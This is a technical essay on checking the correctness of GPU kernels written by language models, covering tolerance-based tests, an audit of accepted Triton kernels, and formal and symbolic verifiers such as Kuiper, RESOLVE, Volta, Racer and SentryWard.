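A theorem about a neural network applies to a real GPU only if the kernels meet their specifications. Engineers usually check this by running each kernel on a few random inputs and accepting it if the output is close enough to a trusted reference. KernelBench allows an error of 10⁻⁴ in FP32 and 10⁻² in 16-bit formats. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row sum to 1, so a typical value is about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass, and two machine-written kernels did pass without doing the required computation.

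Testing at a single shape misses other faults. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes 24 kernels, nine with a planted mistake, such as a missing 1/√d in attention. A test that varied the inputs and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference caught all nine and passed the 15 correct kernels. Planted mistakes can't show how common such faults are in practice. Measuring that requires checking kernels that somebody has already accepted.

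### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, used twelve requirements to audit a public collection of Triton kernels that language models had written to replace PyTorch operations. They kept 2,638 kernels with a recorded speedup, the collection's only sign that a kernel had passed its checks.

| Requirement | Kernels that failed |
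|---|---|
| Correct values on random and extreme inputs | 608 |
| Correct gradients | Not applicable |
| Correct values at other shapes | 420 |
| Reordered sums within a rounding bound | 351 |
| Correct on an input that exposes a bad summation order | 136 |
| Same bits in five runs | 126 |
| Correct in FP32, FP16 and BF16 | 287 |
| An FP32 running total even for FP16 inputs | 352 |
| NaNs and infinities in the same places as the reference | 868 |
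| Same treatment of subnormal numbers | 238 |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 |
| Within the GPU's limits on registers and memory | Not applicable |

The gradient check didn't apply because these kernels only compute the forward pass, and the collection lacked the data for the hardware check. The check for identical bits also tests whether a kernel returns the same piece of memory on every call, which makes a second call overwrite the first result. Twenty-five kernels did this, including a matrix product with a recorded speedup of 4.04 times.

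Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check. 39.5% of all the kernels lost a NaN or an infinity, changed their output between runs, reused memory, or crashed, which are failures at any tolerance.

Lost NaNs and infinities account for most of the 39.5%, which falls to 8.7% without the check for them. Losing a NaN is a fault in a kernel meant to replace a PyTorch operation that would have passed it on. A NaN is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number hides the problem. However, the auditors put the NaNs into the inputs on purpose, and the kernels' writers may never have considered them. The 39.5% is less relevant to readers who care only about wrong answers on ordinary inputs.

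KernelBench's own test accepted 1,487 of the kernels that failed the audit and rejected only 14 that passed it. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 broken and 8 to have real errors whose importance depends on the tolerance, and discarded the other 7 as outside the audit's scope. A second collection, of kernels written directly in CUDA, did better. Excluding low-precision failures, 43 of its 213 kernels failed, mostly at new shapes, and only one returned wrong values at the original shape.

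### How Kuiper relates rounded numbers to real ones

A proof of correctness can't require the kernel and its reference to return the same bits, because correct kernels add in different orders. Kuiper, a language for writing GPU programs together with proofs about them, handles this with a relation between floating-point numbers and real numbers (Vedadi Gargary et al.).

Write x ≈ r if the floating-point number x stands for the real number r. A proof can establish this relation in only a few ways. A constant in the program stands for its own value. If x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then

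x ⊕ y ≈ r + s,

where ⊕ is the GPU's rounded addition and + is exact addition. The other arithmetic operations have similar rules, and Kuiper assumes similar rules for library functions such as square roots and exponentials.

Suppose a kernel adds four inputs a, b, c and d, which stand for the real numbers r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. For a running sum, applying the addition rule three times gives

((a ⊕ b) ⊕ c) ⊕ d ≈ ((r₁ + r₂) + r₃) + r₄.

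For a sum split into halves, it gives

(a ⊕ b) ⊕ (c ⊕ d) ≈ (r₁ + r₂) + (r₃ + r₄).

The right-hand sides are equal because exact addition is associative. Both kernels therefore meet the specification "the output stands for r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄". With the inputs 1000, 4, 4 and 4 and three significant digits, the first kernel returns 1000 and the second returns 1010, and both results stand for 1012. Kuiper can't prove that the two outputs are equal, and it shouldn't be able to, because they differ in this example.

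If a faulty kernel ignores d, the rules give only r₁ + r₂ + r₃ for its output, so the proof, which uses no tolerance, fails.

### RESOLVE's path from a fast kernel to a proof

Kuiper covers only part of CUDA, and the fastest kernels use asynchronous copies and other features that it doesn't model. RESOLVE starts by replacing such a kernel with a simpler one, once its determinism tester has found no variation between runs.

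1. It compares the new kernel, called the candidate, with a trusted reference. If their bits agree on every test, it stops there.
2. Otherwise, an AI agent rewrites both programs with as little concurrency as possible. Each simplified program must return the same bits as its original on every test.
3. Agents translate both simplified programs into Kuiper, compile the results for the GPU, and check that the bits still match.
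4. An agent writes a specification from the reference alone, so a mistake in the candidate can't influence it.
5. Agents prove that both Kuiper programs meet that specification.

The rewriting largely undoes the optimization. The simplified program cannot use barriers, atomics or exchanges between threads, and the agent may split a fused kernel into several launches. Most simplified programs run in a single thread. The exceptions are those for kernels that use tensor cores, whose rounding is hard to imitate in ordinary code. These programs keep the tensor-core instruction and the 32 threads it needs.

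The table shows what supports each link in the argument.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The original kernel always returns the same bits | Tests |
| The simplified program matches the original | Tests for identical bits |
| The Kuiper program matches the simplified one | Tests for identical bits |
| The Kuiper program meets the specification | Proof |
| The specification fully determines the output | Human review |

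The conclusion about the original kernel is therefore not proved. Comparing bits is much stricter than comparing within a tolerance, but it can still miss a difference that appears only for rare inputs. If the original treats an input of exactly 0.5 differently from its neighbours and the agent overlooks this, random tests will probably miss it too. RESOLVE's test inputs include ties, boundary values and awkward magnitudes to make this less likely.

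The human review matters because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. A kernel that returns random numbers can meet the specification "the output is a table of the right shape". Vedadi Gargary and colleagues read the specifications of all the kernels they proved in their KernelBench study and found that each specification fully determined the output.

### Eleven proofs out of fourteen

In that study, 15 of the 100 candidates matched the reference bit for bit and needed no proof. The two empty kernels mentioned earlier, which were supposed to compute the activation functions ELU and hardtanh, failed at this stage even though they had passed KernelBench's tests. They may have passed those tests because the output memory still held the answer the reference had just computed. A loose tolerance can hardly explain it, since the outputs of these functions are not tiny.

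The researchers took 14 of the remaining kernels through the whole process, and 11 succeeded. Two of the other three used machine instructions for fast approximations or special rounding that Kuiper doesn't yet describe, but these should be easy to add. The third computed a sigmoid with a polynomial in place of the exponential. The approximation may be accurate enough, but it isn't the same function, so the two can't be proved equal.

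The median kernel took 143 minutes, of which the specification and proof took 112 and the rewriting 29. The slowest took almost six hours. Proving also used far more tokens than rewriting, with a median of 5.5 million input tokens per kernel, because the agent rereads everything at each attempt. This much time and computation is acceptable for a kernel that will run on thousands of GPUs, but too much for checking every draft an agent produces.

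The same study covers a much harder kernel, which fuses part of a language model's layer. It multiplies the input by two weight matrices, passes one product through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other product entry by entry. Fusing these steps made the block up to 2.5 times faster than in PyTorch. The researchers say no compiler produces this fusion automatically. They tested versions in CUTLASS (NVIDIA's C++ library for matrix products), Triton and Gluon (a lower-level relative of Triton), at a size typical of a large model.

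None of the three matched PyTorch's output bit for bit. The researchers proved the CUTLASS and Gluon versions correct, each in roughly an hour after 16 to 17 minutes of rewriting. They didn't prove the Triton version separately because it matched Gluon's output bit for bit in every test, so its correctness depends on one more step that was tested but not proved. These proofs were faster than the KernelBench ones because the agents could use many existing Kuiper proofs about matrix products.

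RESOLVE still cannot fully handle mega-kernels. It could simplify FlashMoE after an agent repaired the kernel, but could not specify it because FlashMoE chooses experts by finding the largest score. LUCE uses instructions that need 128 threads at once, while RESOLVE's rewriting stage can handle at most 32.

### Comparing two kernels as formulas

Symbolic equivalence checking avoids both the rewriting and the agents. A checker runs the kernel on symbols such as x₀ and x₁ instead of numbers, so each output entry becomes a formula. It does the same for the reference and then tries to prove that the formulas are equal.

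Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, built a checker of this kind called Volta. It takes two kernels in PTX, the lowest-level GPU language that NVIDIA documents, which compilers for CUDA and Triton both produce. One of their examples compares a plain softmax with the running softmax from FlashAttention. With two inputs a and b, the plain version's first output is

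eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If M is the larger input, the running version gives

e^(a − M) / (e^(a − M) + e^(b − M)).

To compare them, multiply each numerator by the other denominator and subtract. The difference is

e^(2a − M) + e^(a + b − M) − e^(2a − M) − e^(a + b − M) = 0.

Volta relies on a theorem that such a sum of exponentials, each multiplied by a polynomial, is zero for all inputs only if the terms with the same exponent cancel. It can therefore check whether the sum is zero by collecting those terms. Z3, a general-purpose solver, did not solve the FlashAttention formulas.

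Volta runs the threads in one fixed order and reports a race if two threads access the same memory with no barrier between the accesses and at least one of them writes. The researchers proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formulas, and they confirmed the central step with a proof checker. The method works only if the thread count, the tensor sizes, every branch and every memory address are known in advance. Volta handles barriers and the older tensor-core instructions but not asynchronous copies. It compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way.

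Volta proved equivalence in 26 comparisons, including matrix products, a convolution written by a language model, and FlashAttention with tensor cores. Each attention kernel took less than three minutes to verify. Volta also rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial that omit synchronization within a warp. These kernels rely on a warp's threads running in step, as they did on older GPUs, but NVIDIA no longer guarantees this.

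*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) extends this approach to find bugs in production code. It also reads PTX, but it runs all the blocks and can follow several launches in a row. It models tensor cores, atomics and asynchronous copies, and rejects a kernel if it can't determine the order of its memory accesses. To save time, it proves one output entry and reuses the proof for others whose formulas differ only in input names. One attention kernel with 2,048 output entries needed only 16 proofs, which cut the time from 205 seconds to 17.

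Of the 2,408 kernels checked, Racer proved 1,698 equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and did not accept 499. The study found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. Developers or independent contributors have so far confirmed 41 of the new ones. The bugs show several ways ordinary tests miss errors.

- A function called hardshrink should set inputs of size up to 0.5 to zero. One library kept an input of exactly 0.5, which random tests almost never produce.
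- A kernel added its partial sums into memory that it had never cleared. The answer was right only if the memory already held zeros.
- Another kernel computed 64 correct results and then wrote 4,032 more numbers past the end of its output, where no test looks.
- A normalization kernel stored 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε a small constant. To recover v, it should have squared and inverted the stored number and subtracted ε. It added ε instead and got v + 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result is 1.00002, close enough to pass.

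Vu and Tan judge that even testing every possible input would find at most 47 of the 82 bugs. Volta found nine, and NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer found 18. This comparison favours Racer, because the list contains only bugs that the Racer study found. The 1,698 successes also vary in strength. Some references came from a language model, and others were the same kernel in a different configuration, so comparing them would miss any mistake common to both.

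### Asynchronous copies and early barriers

On recent NVIDIA GPUs, one warp often starts copying the next tile into shared memory while another has the tensor cores multiply the current one. Neither warp waits for the hardware to finish, so the program needs barriers that track unfinished copies. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such kernels.

A barrier of this type counts the bytes that have yet to arrive and opens when the count reaches zero. Suppose a thread adds 100 bytes to the count and starts a copy, then adds 50 bytes and starts a second copy. If the first copy finishes before the thread adds the 50 bytes, the count reaches zero and the barrier opens early. The tensor cores may then multiply a tile that hasn't arrived. In most runs the thread adds the 50 bytes in time and the result is correct. Adding all 150 bytes before starting the first copy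 removes the problem.

SentryWard simulates the kernel once and then checks whether any other order of events could open a barrier too early. If none could, it builds one graph of which events must come before which, and uses it to look for races and for memory that the program releases while it is still being read. It compares the kernel's formulas with those of a PyTorch reference only after these checks. It reads PTX at fixed shapes and models the copy engine, the newest tensor cores and their dedicated memory. It assumes that a write becomes visible to all threads at once, which real GPUs don't guarantee.

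The researchers applied it to 189 configurations of kernels from 12 libraries and compilers. It verified 105, in a median of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64. Another 17 had branches that depend on the data, which it doesn't support. One of the flagged kernels came from FlashMLA, an attention library. It had passed all 1,534 of its tests, but when the researchers delayed one read, it gave wrong outputs on 637 of them. After they added a barrier, it passed every test under the same delay.

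A flagged kernel may still give correct results. In one CUTLASS kernel, the source code lacked a wait, but NVIDIA's compiler inserted one, so the machine code was correct. The developers still fixed the source, which was sensible because another compiler version might not add the wait.

ProofWright works on CUDA source code. As Vu and Tan describe it, language models annotate the kernel for VerCors, a program verifier, which then checks how the kernel uses memory and threads. Separate proofs in the proof checker Rocq relate the kernel to a PyTorch specification, but a person has to confirm that the specification and the annotations agree. The published proofs of functional correctness cover only some elementwise kernels.

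| Tool | Input | Tensor cores | Asynchronous copies | Races | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | PTX | Older instructions | No | Detects them in one block | 26 comparisons proved |
| Racer | PTX | Yes | Yes | Detects them, or refuses the kernel | 1,698 of 2,408 kernels proved in some configuration |
| SentryWard | PTX | Including the newest | Yes | Detects them for all schedules it models | 105 of 189 configurations verified |
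| ProofWright | CUDA source | No | No | Proves thread safety | Some elementwise kernels |

Volta, Racer and SentryWard all treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Their proofs also cover one set of shapes at a time, and RESOLVE assumes fixed shapes too. Untested shapes are a reasonable worry, since 420 kernels in the audit failed at new shapes. To cover them, an engineer has to rerun the checker for each shape in use, which is practical when a check takes 15 seconds per kernel but slow when it takes two hours.

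### Exponentials, ties, small formats, atomics and closed libraries

Approximated exponentials complicate the proof because a polynomial never equals an exponential exactly. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues give the example of two kernels that use Taylor series of degree 10 and 11. At x = 1, the degree-10 series is off by about 0.00000003, which is less than FP32 rounding error at that size. RESOLVE still has to reject the pair, because the two polynomials are different functions.

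The same rule is lenient towards library functions. CUDA offers an accurate exponential and a faster, rougher one, and Kuiper gives both the same specification. A kernel can therefore pass if it uses the rough exponential but fail if it uses a polynomial that approximates the function more accurately. Racer has a partial remedy for compiled code, in which a logarithm may appear as a long series of bit operations and multiplications. It recognises standard routines that its developers have already described and replaces each with the function it is meant to compute.

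Finding the position of the largest value is harder to specify than finding the value itself. If the exact scores of two experts are 2.001 and 2.002, both round to 2.00 at three significant digits, and a kernel that breaks ties in favour of the first expert picks the wrong one. Kuiper's relation can't help, because the real numbers that the two scores stand for don't determine how the rounded scores compare. This is why RESOLVE couldn't specify FlashMoE's router. The researchers suggest taking the choice of experts as given and proving only the part that handles full experts. A looser specification could accept any expert whose score is close enough to the highest, but that would bring back a tolerance.

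With small number formats, the proofs instead accept too much. Volta treats a conversion from FP32 to a smaller format as if it changed nothing, so it would accept a kernel that rounds its attention scores to FP8 before the softmax as equivalent to one that keeps them in FP32. In the audit, 352 kernels failed to keep an FP32 running total for FP16 inputs, and a proof over the real numbers would accept any of them whose formula is otherwise right. Detecting the lost precision takes a numerical test, such as the one described earlier that looks for the pattern of a particular rounding.

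The tools handle atomic operations differently. RESOLVE rejects kernels whose floating-point atomic adds can produce different bits from run to run. Racer accepts them because it models addition as exact, so the order doesn't affect the total. However, it rejects kernels that use the value an atomic operation returns, such as a counter value used to decide which tokens an expert drops. Volta doesn't support atomics.

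Closed libraries such as cuBLAS ship only as machine code, without source or PTX, so Volta, Racer and SentryWard can't analyze them. RESOLVE can sometimes work around this, because it needs only a simple program that returns the same bits as the library. Its reference for the fused kernel ran in PyTorch, whose matrix products normally call cuBLAS, so the agents presumably had to reproduce the library's order of addition. The match with cuBLAS then rests on testing, which would have to be repeated for a new version of the library. Even for open kernels, a proof about PTX assumes that NVIDIA's closed assembler translates it correctly.

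### What a proof over the real numbers leaves out

Volta correctly proves that the plain and running versions of softmax in its example are the same function of real numbers. Because the proof uses exact arithmetic, it doesn't account for the overflow that makes the plain version unfit for use. That version doesn't subtract the largest input, so for the inputs 100, 0, 0 and 0, e¹⁰⁰ overflows FP32, and the first output is infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. The running version returns 1 for that output.

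The real numbers also don't include NaNs or infinities, so RESOLVE's proof over the reals can't detect the most common failure in the audit, in which a kernel turns a NaN into an ordinary number.

Kuiper's relation ≈ sets no limit on error. Suppose a kernel starts with 1000 and adds 4 a thousand times, keeping three significant digits. Each addition gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, so the kernel returns 1000 when the exact sum is 5000. By Kuiper's rules, this 1000 stands for 5000. The rules would all still hold even if every floating-point number stood for every real number. A proof is informative only because Kuiper keeps the meaning of ≈ hidden, so the proof has to follow the program's operations one by one. It shows that the kernel evaluates the right formula, but doesn't show how many digits of the result are correct.

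A separate error bound could supply that number. Driscoll and colleagues are sceptical of worst-case bounds, because contrived inputs can make the error of a reordered sum huge. That is a good reason not to demand one bound for all inputs, but their view seems too pessimistic when the sizes of the inputs are known. For example, the standard bound keeps the error of a 4,096-term dot product in FP32 below 0.025% of the sum of the absolute products. The bound does not apply to the thousand additions above, because it requires nu to be below 1 and nu is about 5. An engineer would learn from this that the kernel needs a wider running total, even though the proof over the real numbers succeeded.
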